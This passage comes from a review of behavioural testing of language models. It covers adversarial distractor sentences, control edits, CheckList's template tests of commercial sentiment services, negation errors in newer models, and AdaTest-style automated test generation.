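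An older experiment also suggests that the surrounding words cause errors. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", they could add "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." They tried several such sentences per question and kept the one that lowered the model's score the most. The BiDAF model's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.5 to 34.3. When one sentence was chosen at random instead, it fell to 45.7, while people's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2.

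This drop is compatible with the 79% accuracy that BiDAF reached with distractors present, because Jia and Liang combined a fake answer of the right type with wording copied from the question, while most names in an ordinary paragraph have no such wording around them. One participant in the Errudite study found that about 18% of BiDAF's errors occur when the question shares many words with a sentence that does not contain the answer. That percentage excludes the questions BiDAF answered correctly, so it shows only that the pattern is common among errors. Together, though, these results suggest that similar wording misleads BiDAF more than a matching answer type does.

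Current models are also vulnerable to distractors designed to mislead them. *EXCISE* (2026) adds a sentence to medical exam questions to make one wrong option look attractive. Nine open models, some of them built for medicine or for step-by-step reasoning, scored 19 to 32 points lower with the added sentence. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of the altered questions and found none in which the added sentence changed the correct answer.

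An edit that fails to correct an answer does not rule out the suspected cause either. In the 56 cases where BiDAF moved on to another distractor, the first one may well have caused the original error, and the second then caused a new one. Ma and colleagues had the same difficulty with AI agents, where several different changes could each turn the same failed task into a success. In such cases, it makes little sense to look for a single cause.

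Knowing the cause of an error is not enough to repair it. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they changed the fake answers and moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

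### The need for a control edit

Some participants in the Errudite study worried that edits might have unintended side effects. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed in *Compared to What?* that this problem can be serious. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, changed its answers to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence of each question. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

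Any edit to a text changes its wording as well as the feature under test, and a change in wording alone can change a language model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a control, usually a paraphrase that changes about as many words. The amount of change should match because heavier paraphrasing can change more answers. On a question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, the small model Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers when paraphrasing altered 5% of the text, and 14% when it altered 60%.

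They used this method to re-examine an earlier study's conclusion that a patient's gender and writing style influence models' medical advice. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests found an effect larger than that of a paraphrase, and none of the 5 involved gender. The method can detect effects where they exist. When the researchers asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the small model's answers. They also found a bias when a model had to decide whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the odds of "professor" by roughly 40%, although the model usually favored one occupation so strongly that its answer stayed the same. The null results on medical advice are harder to interpret, because that study used only 100 cases and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly.

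The distractor experiment had no control edit. Replacing a different name in the same 192 paragraphs with "#" would show how many errors disappear when the text changes but the chosen distractor stays. Without that figure, the 48% is best treated as an upper estimate of how many of these errors the distractor itself explains. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) recommends concluding only "sensitivity under a specified intervention" from any such test.

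### Editing the inputs and steps of current models

Editing a chatbot's prompt can expose a cause of error that other methods miss. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes asking Google's Gemma for a short script introduction to go with the tabloid headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma invented a long story about the actor's secret charity work. When the researchers changed "Crew" to "Fans", the charity story disappeared, which suggests that the model had taken "gave the crew" literally. Even with access to a description of the model's internal activity, an AI agent had predicted that the change would make no difference.

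When models work in many steps, researchers can also edit the steps. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, does this for teams of agents in which one agent directs the others. DoVer uses a language model to guess, from the record of a failed task, which step went wrong. It then rewrites the plan or instruction at that point, keeps everything before it, and runs the rest again three times. In one case, the guess was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The researchers rejected this guess because the agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again did not help.

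Many tests gave no clear result. On the easier of two sets of tasks from GAIA, a collection of questions for AI assistants, 35% of the 63 edits confirmed the guess being tested, meaning that at least two of the three new runs succeeded. Another 13% partly confirmed it, 24% refuted it and 29% were inconclusive. On the harder set, 58% of 99 edits were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the new instruction. One agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool to do it. After the researchers added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three tasks on which its edits had been inconclusive.

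A successful rerun does not prove that the guess was right, since a change elsewhere might have worked too. *EDIT* (2026) tests this possibility for models that grade answers by reasoning through a marking scheme. When a model reached the wrong mark, the researchers rewrote the step that their method identified as the source of the error and let the model continue from there four times. In biology, 33.5% of these rewrites led to the correct mark at least once, compared with 30.0% when they rewrote a random step from a similar position. For history, the figures were 22.0% and 16.6%. The method found steps that mattered more than others, but rewriting a random step would probably have produced most of the corrections too.

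## Commercial sentiment services tested with CheckList

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, starts from a list of language skills, whereas paraphrase rules and error groups start from existing text. A tester picks a skill, such as handling negation, writes new sentences that depend on it, and counts how many the model gets wrong. The researchers tested three commercial sentiment services: Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend. They ran the same tests on BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews.

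CheckList arranges tests in a grid. Each row is a skill, which the researchers call a capability, and each column is one of three types of test. The researchers suggest ten capabilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant additions, names of people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, working out whom a pronoun refers to, working out who did what to whom, and logical consistency. Testers should add others that matter for their own task.

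| Type of test | Inputs | Expectation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Short new sentences | A stated label | "That cabin crew is extraordinary" is positive |
| Invariance | A text and an edited copy | The same label for both | In a tweet to an airline, "Cuba" becomes "Canada" |
| Directional expectation | A text and an edited copy | A change in a stated direction, or at least none in the opposite one | Adding "You are lame." must not make a tweet's score more positive |

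Minimum functionality tests resemble unit tests, which check single parts of a program. Invariance and directional tests adapt metamorphic testing, a technique for programs whose correct output is hard to state. The tester needs only a rule for how the outputs for the original and altered texts should relate, so the texts can be unlabelled. Ribeiro and colleagues used tweets to airlines. To ignore trivial fluctuations, they counted an invariance failure only if the label changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1.

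### One negation test, from template to failure rate

Writing hundreds of sentences by hand is slow, so testers write templates, sentences with slots that a program fills from word lists. One of the researchers' negation tests uses the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Suppose the lists are:

- negation: "didn't", "can't say I"
- positive verb: "love", "like"
- thing: "food", "flight", "service"

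The program forms every combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". Ten entries per list would give 1,000. The expected label for every sentence is negative, so the tester labels the template only once.

CheckList can also suggest words for the lists. The tester leaves a gap, as in "I really ___ the flight", and RoBERTa generates "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret" to fill it. The tester then sorts these words into positive and negative.

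The program then sends every sentence to the service and computes the failure rate. Google's service had a failure rate of 76.4% on this template with longer lists.

That number depends on which labels the test accepts as well as on the model. If the only acceptable label is negative, "neutral" counts as a failure, although some readers would call "I didn't love the food" lukewarm. For sentences like "The food is not poor", the researchers accepted either positive or neutral.

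### Results from 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. The failure rates below are percentages and apply to the services as they were then.

| Test | Example and expected label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentiment words | "I despised that aircraft": negative | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
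| Neutral statement | "The company is Australian": neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated neutral statement | "This aircraft is not private": neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negated criticism | "The food is not poor": positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't": positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
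| Negated praise with words in between | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great": negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Neutral word replaced | "that" becomes "when": same label | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Place name replaced | "Cuba" becomes "Canada": same label | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

All three services failed almost every time when the negation came at the end of the sentence or far from the word it affected. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) says that understanding a negated sentence requires at least recognising the negating word and working out its scope, meaning what it applies to. The results for neutral statements suggest that the services often recognised the word but not its scope. Microsoft's service labelled every plain neutral statement correctly but failed on 40.4% of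 the negated ones, and Amazon's failure rate rose from 4.8% to 74.2%. The services had probably learned to treat "not" as a sign of complaint, which may work well enough on ordinary customer feedback.

Google's service changed its answer for 20.8% of the tweets when the researchers swapped place names, and for 16.2% when they swapped one neutral word for another. Most of the place-name failures may therefore come from a general sensitivity to rewording rather than bias about places. Microsoft's service changed its answer less often for place names than for neutral words. The comparison is rough, because only tweets that mention a place can be used in the place-name test, but the neutral-word rate provides a baseline for judging the place-name rate.

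BERT and RoBERTa did better than all three services on almost every test, except those that required a neutral answer. This surprised the researchers, because the companies advertised their services for social media and regularly improved them with customer feedback, while the two research models had been trained on film reviews. But the research models had other faults. When the researchers filled in the template "I am a {group} {noun}", BERT always rated the sentence negative if the group was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and positive if it was Asian or straight.

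### Why real sentences and test sentences disagree about negation

BERT and RoBERTa scored 91.5% and 93.9% on held-out sentences with a negation, yet BERT failed most of the tests with a late or distant negation. Both results can be correct because the held-out sentences were not limited to those kinds of negation.

The held-out figure is the model's accuracy on real sentences that contain a negation. In many of these sentences, the negation hardly affects the correct label. In the invented example "The film isn't long, but it is dreadful", a model can ignore "isn't" and still get the right answer from "dreadful". High accuracy on these sentences shows that BERT will make few mistakes on similar film reviews, however it reaches its answers.

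The test sentences contain no other clues to the sentiment. In the sentence about the pilot, "great" is the only word with a strong sentiment, and it suggests the wrong label. To answer correctly, the model has to connect "great" with "I wouldn't say", despite the remark about Tuesday between them. BERT failed 74.0% of these tests, so it usually did not make that connection. How many errors it would make in use depends on how often people write this way, which the test does not measure.

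The held-out result limits how common such sentences can be in the film reviews. BERT mislabelled 8.5% of the sentences with a negation. If it failed 74% of those built like the sentence about the pilot, such sentences could make up at most 11.5% of the sentences with a negation (8.5 ÷ 74), and fewer if some of the errors had other causes.

The researchers' summary that both models fail simple negation is too harsh on RoBERTa. It failed only 2.6% of sentences like "The food is not poor" and 7.2% of those with negation at the end. Its 95.4% failure rate on negated neutral statements has little to do with negation, since it also failed 81.8% of neutral statements without negation. The film reviews had only positive and negative labels, so neither model had learned to answer "neutral". The researchers counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between one third and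 two thirds. This rule makes the test about the pilot stricter, because an undecided prediction counts as neutral and therefore as a failure.

### Trying CheckList with other testers

The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service already tested it on public datasets and the team's own collections, including one for negation. After fixing a bug, the team added examples to these collections. In a session of about five hours with Ribeiro and colleagues, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to build about 20. Some covered cases the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou", implied negation ("I wish it was good") and complaints that depend on what a customer expects ("There was no AC").

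The team found many bugs it had not known about and said it would adopt the method. The researchers did not report the number of bugs, and the session had no comparison group. Five hours of concentrated testing with expert help might have found some of the same bugs without CheckList.

A second study included a comparison group. Eighteen people from industry and universities, all with some training in language processing, had two hours to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions on Quora ask the same thing. Six worked without guidance, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six received both the descriptions and the template tools. All 18 wrote only minimum functionality tests.

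Participants then rated the severity of each test's failures on the five-point scale described earlier, where 2 is a minor bug and 4 is a severe one that may make the model unfit for production. The last row of the table shows the number of tests rated 3 or higher, where 3 is a bug worth investigating and fixing.

| Average per person | No guidance | Capabilities listed | Capabilities and templates |
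|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came with the list of capabilities. People without it mainly tested typos, vocabulary and synonyms, while those who had it tested every capability on it. Templates added 0.7 serious bugs, a small difference given how much people within each group varied. The count also includes each weakness once for every test that found it.

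Templates made each test far larger, and passing a larger test is stronger evidence that a model works. A model that fails 20% of the time on some kind of sentence has about a one-in-three chance of passing five independent cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With 198 cases, it would almost certainly fail some. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that people without templates often tested the right idea but missed the bug because their examples were too few or too similar.

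### Objections to template tests

Template sentences are often stilted, and a model might fail them only because its training data contained nothing similar. Ribeiro and colleagues reply that minimum functionality tests should be easy for any model that has the skill being tested. Their reply is convincing for "The food is not poor", but less so for the remark about Tuesday, which few customers would write.

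Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, provide some evidence that the failures templates reveal are not limited to particular wordings. Five people independently wrote templates to test a filter for offensive content at Microsoft. Retraining the filter on the sentences from any one person's templates lowered its failure rate on the other four people's sentences as well, although the five sets had almost no sentences in common. But the researchers had asked for templates that produced offensive sentences, so the filter may partly have learned to flag short sentences of this kind.

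The same study shows how much the results depend on the tester. The original filter's average failure rate ranged from 20% to 38% across the five testers' sets of tests. It failed one person's negation tests between 32% and 46% of the time, depending on the kind of negation, but another person's only 2.6% of the time. A developer with only the easier set would have concluded that the filter handled negation well. The testers found it hard to write templates from scratch and produced five to seven in an hour.

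A list of capabilities shows testers what to test, but they still have to come up with the sentences. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the templates instead. On average, 30.9% of the resulting sentiment tests exposed an error. To check the expected labels, several models vote, and the system changes labels that appear to be wrong. This saves work, but if most of the voting models mislabel sentences with late negations, for example, the vote could replace a correct label with a wrong one.

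Even a sound test can make a model look worse than it is. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that if a model makes any errors at all, someone can collect a set of inputs on which it scores zero. That score is little evidence of the model's ability. CheckList partly avoids this problem because its failure rates are calculated over every sentence a template produces, including those the model gets right. Bowman cites it as an example of more careful evaluation. But Ribeiro and colleagues chose to print tests with high failure rates. Their results show that these bugs existed, but their average would not be a useful measure of the services overall.

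Bowman also warns against treating the failures of old models as failures of current ones. In a sample of ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference, none examined a model released after the summer of 2019. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

Passing a test, however, proves little. *DECK* (2022), which presents behavioural tests for models that detect depression from text, says the tests are suited to revealing weaknesses but not strengths, and recommends using them alongside ordinary accuracy measures. The commercial services passed simple fairness tests, for example, but a later search found unfair answers from Microsoft's service. Testers can always write more templates, and Bhatt and colleagues found no clear point at which a lack of failures would justify calling a model bug-free.

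### Negation and similar skills in newer models

Large language models can label sentiment without special training, so researchers have applied tests like CheckList's to them. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 invariance and directional tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The average failure rate was 18% across four tasks and 25% on sentiment. The sentiment inputs came from the same film-review collection used to train BERT and RoBERTa. Across all the tasks, 27% of the tests that added a negation failed because the answer did not change.

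Many of these failures were false alarms. The researchers read more than 900 of the failures and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was the edit, as when a supposedly harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". Chance also contributed, since only 28% of the failed tests failed again in all nine repeat runs. The tests missed errors too. In about 27% of all cases, the model's original answer was wrong but the test passed because the model's two answers were related as expected.

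*From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which summarises the same study, adds that a failed test gives little indication of how to repair the model. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a failure to a place in the code, but the cause of a model's failure may be spread across billions of learned parameters.

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and some later work uses even older ones. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (Karanam and Bhargav, 2026) tested DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, on about 200 film-review sentences. Inserting a negation changed the model's label only 28.5% of the time. This low figure reflects faulty tests as well as the model's mistakes. The program that inserted the negations produced sentences with no clear meaning, such as "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence". A longer review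 may also contain several criticisms, and one "not" cannot reverse them all.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence about recent models in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six datasets, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", and checked whether a model changed its answer. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52.0% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 39.7% of the time. When the models changed their answers, they nearly always named something of the right kind, such as another city.

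CheckList exposed a similar failure in 2020. When told that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, a large BERT model trained on SQuAD answered "Mark" to the question "Who is not an actor?" It failed every case of that test. Newer models do better, and size seems to help. Yoon and colleagues tested three versions of Google's Gemma 3, which changed their answers 39.1%, 47.4% and 62.6% of the time, from smallest to largest.

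These questions are artificial too. A person who hears "What is not the capital of Spain?" might assume a slip of the tongue and say "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues screened out 17% of their questions as ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning, but they told the screening model not to reject questions for sounding unusual. Under negation, the models tended to default to one answer, such as Paris for capitals, and they repeated the original answer more often when it was also the default. Treating the negation as a slip gives no reason to expect this pattern, so it does not explain all the repetition.

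Negation errors matter more when the negated sentence forbids something. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and every time under compound negation.

These studies show that some recent models still have trouble with negation, but none ran CheckList's original airline sentences on current commercial services. They therefore do not show whether "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" still causes errors. Typing errors, which also caused failures in the 2020 tests, still lower current models' accuracy in the Brittlebench results.

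A model that fails on negation may still have components that process it correctly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found such components in open models, but components in later layers promote simple shortcuts that override them. Switching off those later components greatly improved accuracy on questions containing a negation.

Fine-tuning can replace this bug with another shortcut. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned the middle-sized Gemma 3 on negated questions, and the share of changed answers on new questions from the same dataset rose from 58.1% to 96.8%. But the model had mostly learned stock replies. Its most common answer to each type of question made up 92% of its replies on average, up from 9%. When that answer was the one it should have avoided, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before fine-tuning. The researchers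 then tried a training method that corrects the model more strongly when it is more confident in its original answer. With this method, the model changed 96.6% of its answers, and its most common reply made up only 13% of the total.

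## A language model proposes tests and a person judges them

CheckList's templates can turn one sentence into hundreds, but a tester has to think of that sentence first. This is the slow part, and phrasings that nobody thinks of go untested. In 2022, Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced AdaTest, a program that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to write new tests resembling the ones a tester already has. The tester discards the bad ones, and the program uses the rest as examples for the next batch. The same tests can later help repair the model being tested.

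### One round of testing

A tester works on one topic at a time. For Microsoft's sentiment service, Ribeiro and Lundberg opened a topic for sentences about people's identities and started it with CheckList tests such as "I am a black woman" and "I am an Asian man". The service should not label any of these negative, and it passed them all. Each round then has four steps:

1. The program chooses about seven tests from the topic and lists them in a prompt. It prefers tests that the service failed or nearly failed, but it avoids tests that resemble each other and skips some at random, so that one early failure does not dominate every prompt. The tests closest to failure go last, because the end of a prompt has the most influence on what GPT-3 writes.
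2. GPT-3 adds one new test to the list. The program repeats this separately, usually 25 to 150 times, because a single long list tends to drift towards one subject.
3. The program sends the new sentences to the service and ranks them by a failure score, which in this topic is the probability that the service gives to "negative".
4. The tester reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and files them in the topic or in a new subtopic.

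The first round produced "I am a racial minority" and "I am tired of being silenced", both of which the service labelled negative. The tester discarded the second because most people would also label it negative. After a few rounds, the tester had many neutral or positive sentences that the service confidently labelled negative, including "I opened a homeless shelter once" and "I am a cancer survivor".

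The tester has to judge the top-ranked tests because the ranking mixes invalid tests with real failures. A sentence ranks high when the service's label conflicts with the expected one, and either label may be wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg say that GPT-3's suggestions are often invalid. The method works as long as a reasonable share of the top few are good, since a person can reject a bad test much faster than write a good one.

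The researchers then ran the same tests on two competing services. Google's service immediately failed tests in most topics. It passed the immigration tests, but one more round of suggestions found that it labelled "I am an immigrant myself" negative. Amazon's service passed the enlarged set of immigration tests, but one further round found related failures, such as "I am a DREAMer" (a name for people who came to the United States as children without legal status). With a fixed set of tests, both services would have seemed to handle immigration well.

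### Climbing towards a failure

One tester was checking how Microsoft's service handled negated praise, and accepted four suggestions in turn, none of which should count as positive. The service's confidence that the text was positive was 0 for "This is not good", 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 0.6 for a similar complaint about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

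The service handled the first two sentences acceptably, but the second came closer to failing. Once the tester had accepted it, the program put it near the end of the next prompt, and GPT-3 wrote variations on it, some of which scored even higher. Through this kind of search, called hill climbing, a tester can start with tests that all pass and reach an error the service makes with high confidence.

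Templates had missed such errors. In the 2020 tests, Microsoft's service failed on 4% of the sentences in one set that included plain praise and on none in a set of negated praise. It did fail on almost all of another set, in which other words separated the negation from the praise. Testers using AdaTest on the same two topics found that the service labelled "Everything was freaking sensational" negative and "I couldn't wait to leave" positive. Small changes in wording often changed the label. The service labelled "I really liked this place" correctly but called "I really like this place" neutral. It also labelled "I will not be coming back" correctly, but switched to positive when "I am sure I can find a better place" was added.

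Because the search looks for failures, its results do not show how common they are, and AdaTest has no equivalent of CheckList's failure rates.

A climb may also end at an isolated mistake. There is no obvious reason why eggs should be harder than pizza, so the tester would need more failures of the same kind before calling this one a bug. A Microsoft article about AdaTest gives two errors that do share a pattern. Commercial sentiment models labelled "I don't think I've ever had a nicer time in my life" and "I don't think that I've ever seen a nicer town" as negative. Both sentences praise something by denying that anything was better, and a tester could write more like them to find out how far the problem extends.

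### Two user studies

Ribeiro and Lundberg first compared AdaTest with CheckList. Ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing tested Microsoft's sentiment service and GPT-2, an older text generator that suggested the next words of a sentence. Each person did eight tasks of eight minutes, using both tools on two topics per model. Every task began with four tests that the model passed. The researchers built a web interface for CheckList that matched AdaTest's and showed the model's output immediately, so that a clumsier interface would not put CheckList at a disadvantage.

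Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, and AdaTest did better in every topic. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, and the difference was one test.

The researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting failures. Several failures can come from the same bug, so the result does not mean that people found five times as many bugs.

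The second study had 24 participants from the United States with no background in programming or data science. Half described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. They looked for acceptable political comments that were flagged as toxic by Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a comment is. For comparison, they used an improved version of the interface of Dynabench, a website where people try to write inputs that a model gets wrong. This interface updated the model's score at every keystroke but offered no suggestions.

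For each side's political opinions in turn, participants spent five minutes with this interface and then ten with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Since AdaTest always came second, some of the gain may be due to what people had already learned about the model. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that learning could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, because that is how much people improved with the plain interface between the first topic and the second. That estimate is probably too high, since people had practised for 15 minutes in total with the two tools before starting the second topic. Even if learning did account for a factor of 2.5, AdaTest still made them about four times as productive.

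Two smaller cases suggest that the language model's proposals give people new ideas for tests as well as saving them time. A bilingual speaker without technical training looked for English sentences that a commercial system translated into Portuguese with the wrong gender. This person found 4 alone, all about relatives and professions, and 32 with AdaTest, on a much wider range of subjects. In the other case, a team was building a model to spot tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to test, for example, that changing a person's name made no difference. It had never tried replacing "Karen will implement the feature" with "I will implement the feature", and AdaTest revealed that the model failed on such changes.

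### Whose judgement decides

In the toxicity study, participants wrote comments both as themselves and as someone on the other political side. They were asked to write only comments that they, or the person they were playing, would consider appropriate to post. Six other people then read the failures attributed to their own side and said whether they could see themselves appropriately posting such comments. They accepted comments by people who shared their politics twice as often as comments by people who were pretending to share them.

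A developer who relied on the pretenders would therefore overestimate how many of that group's comments the filter wrongly blocks. Fine-tuning on the pretenders' tests could be worse, since the filter would learn to accept things that the group's opponents imagine its members saying. Ribeiro and Lundberg conclude that testers should come from the groups a model affects, and that this is practical only with a tool that untrained people can use.

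The result is less clear about toxicity itself. Each of the six raters gave a single answer covering both whether a comment was acceptable and whether they might write it. A polite but crude imitation of a conservative opinion would fail because the raters would not write it, yet the filter would still be wrong to call it toxic. The study shows that outsiders are poor at guessing what a group says, but it does not separate this from the possibility that they misjudge which comments are offensive.

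The raters also represented only the people who might write the comments. A filter serves readers too, but nobody asked progressives whether the comments that conservatives accepted seemed toxic to them, or the reverse. Each group might find bugs that the other would call correct behaviour. More testing cannot settle which group's wishes the filter should follow, so whoever runs the website has to choose.

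Even a single tester may be unsure what to expect. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) extended AdaTest and gave testers a "Not sure" button next to "Pass" and "Fail". The three people who used the new version, AdaTest++, on Microsoft's sentiment service marked about 3% of their saved tests as unsure, and the three who used it on a question-answering bot built on GPT-3 marked about 13%.

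One tester was unsure about the sentence "She is a single mother who is working to support her children", which the service labelled positive. The bot's failures could be hard to distinguish from unclear cases. Rastogi and colleagues list its answer that the best band is "probably Radiohead" among the failures, but testers were unsure about its answer to a question comparing iPhones with Android phones. The researchers suggest that developers use unclear cases to work out what the task requires before they release a model.

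### What testers do with more control

AdaTest suggests tests like the ones a tester has accepted, but the tester cannot directly ask for something different. AdaTest++ accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "Write sentences about friendship". To help people write good requests, Rastogi and colleagues observed how six researchers who study algorithmic harms work, and turned their strategies into fill-in-the-blank prompts.

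One strategy was to form a hypothesis from a single error and test it. When a sentiment model labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one researcher guessed that good news in the first half of a sentence might outweigh bad news in the second. To test a guess like this, a person can use a fill-in prompt to generate many sentences of the same form. The prompt works much like a template, except that GPT-3 writes the contents of the slots.

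Six people who worked at a technology company then had half an hour each to test the service and the bot. They found 0.83 failures per minute, which Rastogi and colleagues compare with 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest in earlier studies. People in those studies had narrower topics and some tests to start from. With only six participants and no comparison group, the study cannot show whether the additions helped. GPT-3 wrote 80% of the failing tests for the sentiment service and 64% of those for the bot, even though the bot was built on GPT-3.

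People still directed the search. They created 27 topics, only two of which overlapped. At first they drew on their own lives (one wrote arithmetic questions because a child's maths book was lying nearby), and later they followed up surprising suggestions. One tester noticed that the sentiment service seemed to rate any explanation of a stigmatised situation as negative. The tester then tried the same idea on another topic, asking for sentences that explained someone's criminal history, and found eight failures.

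Once people had a hypothesis, they also tended to collect only evidence for it. Two of them tested whether the bot failed at simple arithmetic but did not save the questions it got right. Another requested sentences showing bias against Mormons but no neutral sentences about Mormons for comparison.

### Taking the person out of the loop

Later systems automate more of the judging. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, researchers wrote instructions and five to ten example tests for each behaviour. A language model then wrote 3,000 candidates per behaviour, and another model scored them. A program kept the 2,000 highest-scoring candidates, sorted them into 500 groups of similar tests and took the most typical one from each. People decided in advance what a good test looks like and did not have to approve each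 one.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole loop to test assistants that answer questions about meetings. One model, the planner, uses earlier results to choose what kind of reasoning to test next, such as recalling who said something. A second model writes a question of that kind about the transcript and checks that it is natural and answerable. The assistant answers, and an evaluator model scores the answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness. The evaluator's input includes only the transcript, the question and the answer, not the weakness the planner was looking for. A score of 3 or below on either scale counts as a failure.

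AdaTest's advantage could come from the large number of suggestions or from the feedback between rounds, and its experiments don't separate the two. Khairy and colleagues separated them by running their system on five transcripts, both with the planner and with kinds of reasoning chosen at random. Both versions wrote the same number of questions. With the planner, 7.1% of questions exposed failures, compared with 2.9% when the kinds of reasoning were random. The two versions found equally few failures in the first round, and the gap widened as the planner accumulated results. When all 200 questions were written at once, without feedback, 4.5% exposed failures.

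Most of the failures were subtle. The largest group, 27%, were paraphrases that sounded more certain than the speakers had been. Unsupported quantities made up 17%, and statements attributed to the wrong person made up 16%. GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest assistant tested, failed on 5.2% of questions across 20 transcripts, compared with 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Only about a quarter of GPT-5.2-chat's failures scored 2 or lower, so its failure rate depends heavily on the decision to count a 3 as a failure, which people made when they designed the scoring.

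Automatic selection can also inflate the error rate. In AutoTestForge, a system by Xing and colleagues, several models vote on the correct label, and the system discards any test on which they all agree with the expected label. Roughly 31% of the sentiment tests exposed an error, but that is a share of the harder tests that remained. The same study gives mixed evidence about whether people still write better tests. The researchers expanded human-written and model-written templates into full test sets and ran them on four large language models. The sets from human templates exposed errors in 35% of sentiment tests, compared with 20% for those from model-written templates. When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same, the model-written templates exposed more errors.

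### How many automatic tests are invalid

In *ProbeLLM* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues use web searches and code to check the answers to the questions their system writes. Human reviewers found 94% of its questions answerable, 96% unambiguous and 94% paired with a correct answer. Other methods produce more rejects. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), automatic checks rejected 21% of 5,673 model-written candidates. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the program Cho and colleagues used for their invariance tests, reports that between 0% and 70% of apparent failures were false alarms, depending on the edit and the task.

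As models improve, the same share of invalid tests accounts for more of their apparent errors. Huang and colleagues measured an average error rate of 75% for GPT-3.5, from 2023, and 29% for GPT-5.2, from late 2025. If 6% of the questions in each run had a wrong answer key, and the models were marked wrong on all of them, those questions would account for about one in twelve of GPT-3.5's apparent errors and about one in five of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's error rate also depended on which model wrote the questions. It was 32% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 did. Llama may have found more weaknesses or written more faulty questions.

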